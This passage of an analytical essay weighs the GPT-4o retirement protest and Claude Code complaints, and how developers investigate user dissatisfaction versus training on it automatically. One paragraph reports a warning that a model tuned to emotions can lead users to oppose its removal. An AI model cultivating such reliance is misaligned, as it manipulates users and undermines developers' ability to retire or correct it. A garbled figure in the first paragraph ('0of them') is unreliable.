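The 0.1% figure may make the group look smaller than it was. OpenAI gave no head count, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 0of them would be 500,000 people. The figure also appears to be a share of all ChatGPT users, although The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o less attractive. In September 2025 it confirmed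 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

There is good evidence that some users lost something valuable. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user called the sudden loss of a creative partner "a huge blow to business". Users' rights came up nearly twice as often in posts that mentioned losing a choice (28% against 15%), so some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change.

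In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and used a language model to classify 57,419 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Demands to hold OpenAI to account were more common than demands to restore access. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using one human coder on 200 posts.

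OpenAI's usage figures and benchmark scores would not have shown these losses. Even if GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test, a writer might still lose the benefit of months spent learning how to work with GPT-4o.

On the other reading, the attachment was part of the fault that OpenAI was trying to fix, and the protest was a symptom of it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements.

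The protesters were also few and vocal. Wu's full collection contains 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Both collected posts by searching for the protest's hashtag, so their data can't show what other GPT-4o users wanted, let alone users who preferred GPT-5.

Both readings are probably right about some people. Comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond and one from an English-speaking user who found that the new model contradicted itself. The first user's distress doesn't make the second user's complaint about performance less credible. Attachment alone doesn't prove harm. OpenAI could have learned more by following a sample of GPT-4o users after the change, to see whether their work suffered and whether those who had relied on the model for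 comfort were better or worse off.

The number of people affected should influence which model a company makes the default. But if 999 people gain slightly from a change and one loses a great deal, the total benefit may justify the change without justifying a refusal to help that one person. How much someone loses and whether they have alternatives matter more when deciding what help to offer, such as a longer transition or a way to keep using the old model. Notice alone was evidently not enough for these users, since OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the final retirement, compared with none in August, yet posting peaked around the final retirement.

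### What investigation costs

Investigating complaints is slow. Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks, long enough for Cursor to run about 200 of its five-hour training cycles. Delay also reduces users' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

Engineers can also investigate only a few cases. They can trace three bugs, but they can't look into every answer that a user found slightly too long. These small, common dissatisfactions often have no single cause to fix, and automatic training is better suited to them because it can learn from thousands of weak signals at once.

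But automatic training can penalise a model for faults that lie elsewhere. Willison stresses that the Claude Code problems were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. If Anthropic had automatically trained Claude on those complaints, it would have penalised the model for a bug that deleted its reasoning. Claude might have learned to restate its plan at every turn, and could have kept doing so after engineers fixed the bug. Cursor's broken tool calls show that automatic systems also need people to investigate failures, since people had to find out why the reward was failing before they could fix it.

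The most serious drawback of investigating complaints is that it gives the developer discretion. OpenAI decided which complaints about GPT-4o were reasonable, what would satisfy them and when the model had become too unpopular to keep, although it stood to gain from supporting fewer models. Developers also use discretion in automatic training, but they do so when designing the reward and then apply the same rule to everyone. An investigator can treat two similar complaints differently without anyone outside the company finding out.

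A company makes such decisions easier to challenge when it publishes what it knew and when, as Anthropic did in both cases. It would help more if an outside body controlled the complaints. Two government agencies run VAERS, for example, so a vaccine manufacturer can't decide on its own that a cluster of reports isn't worth investigating.
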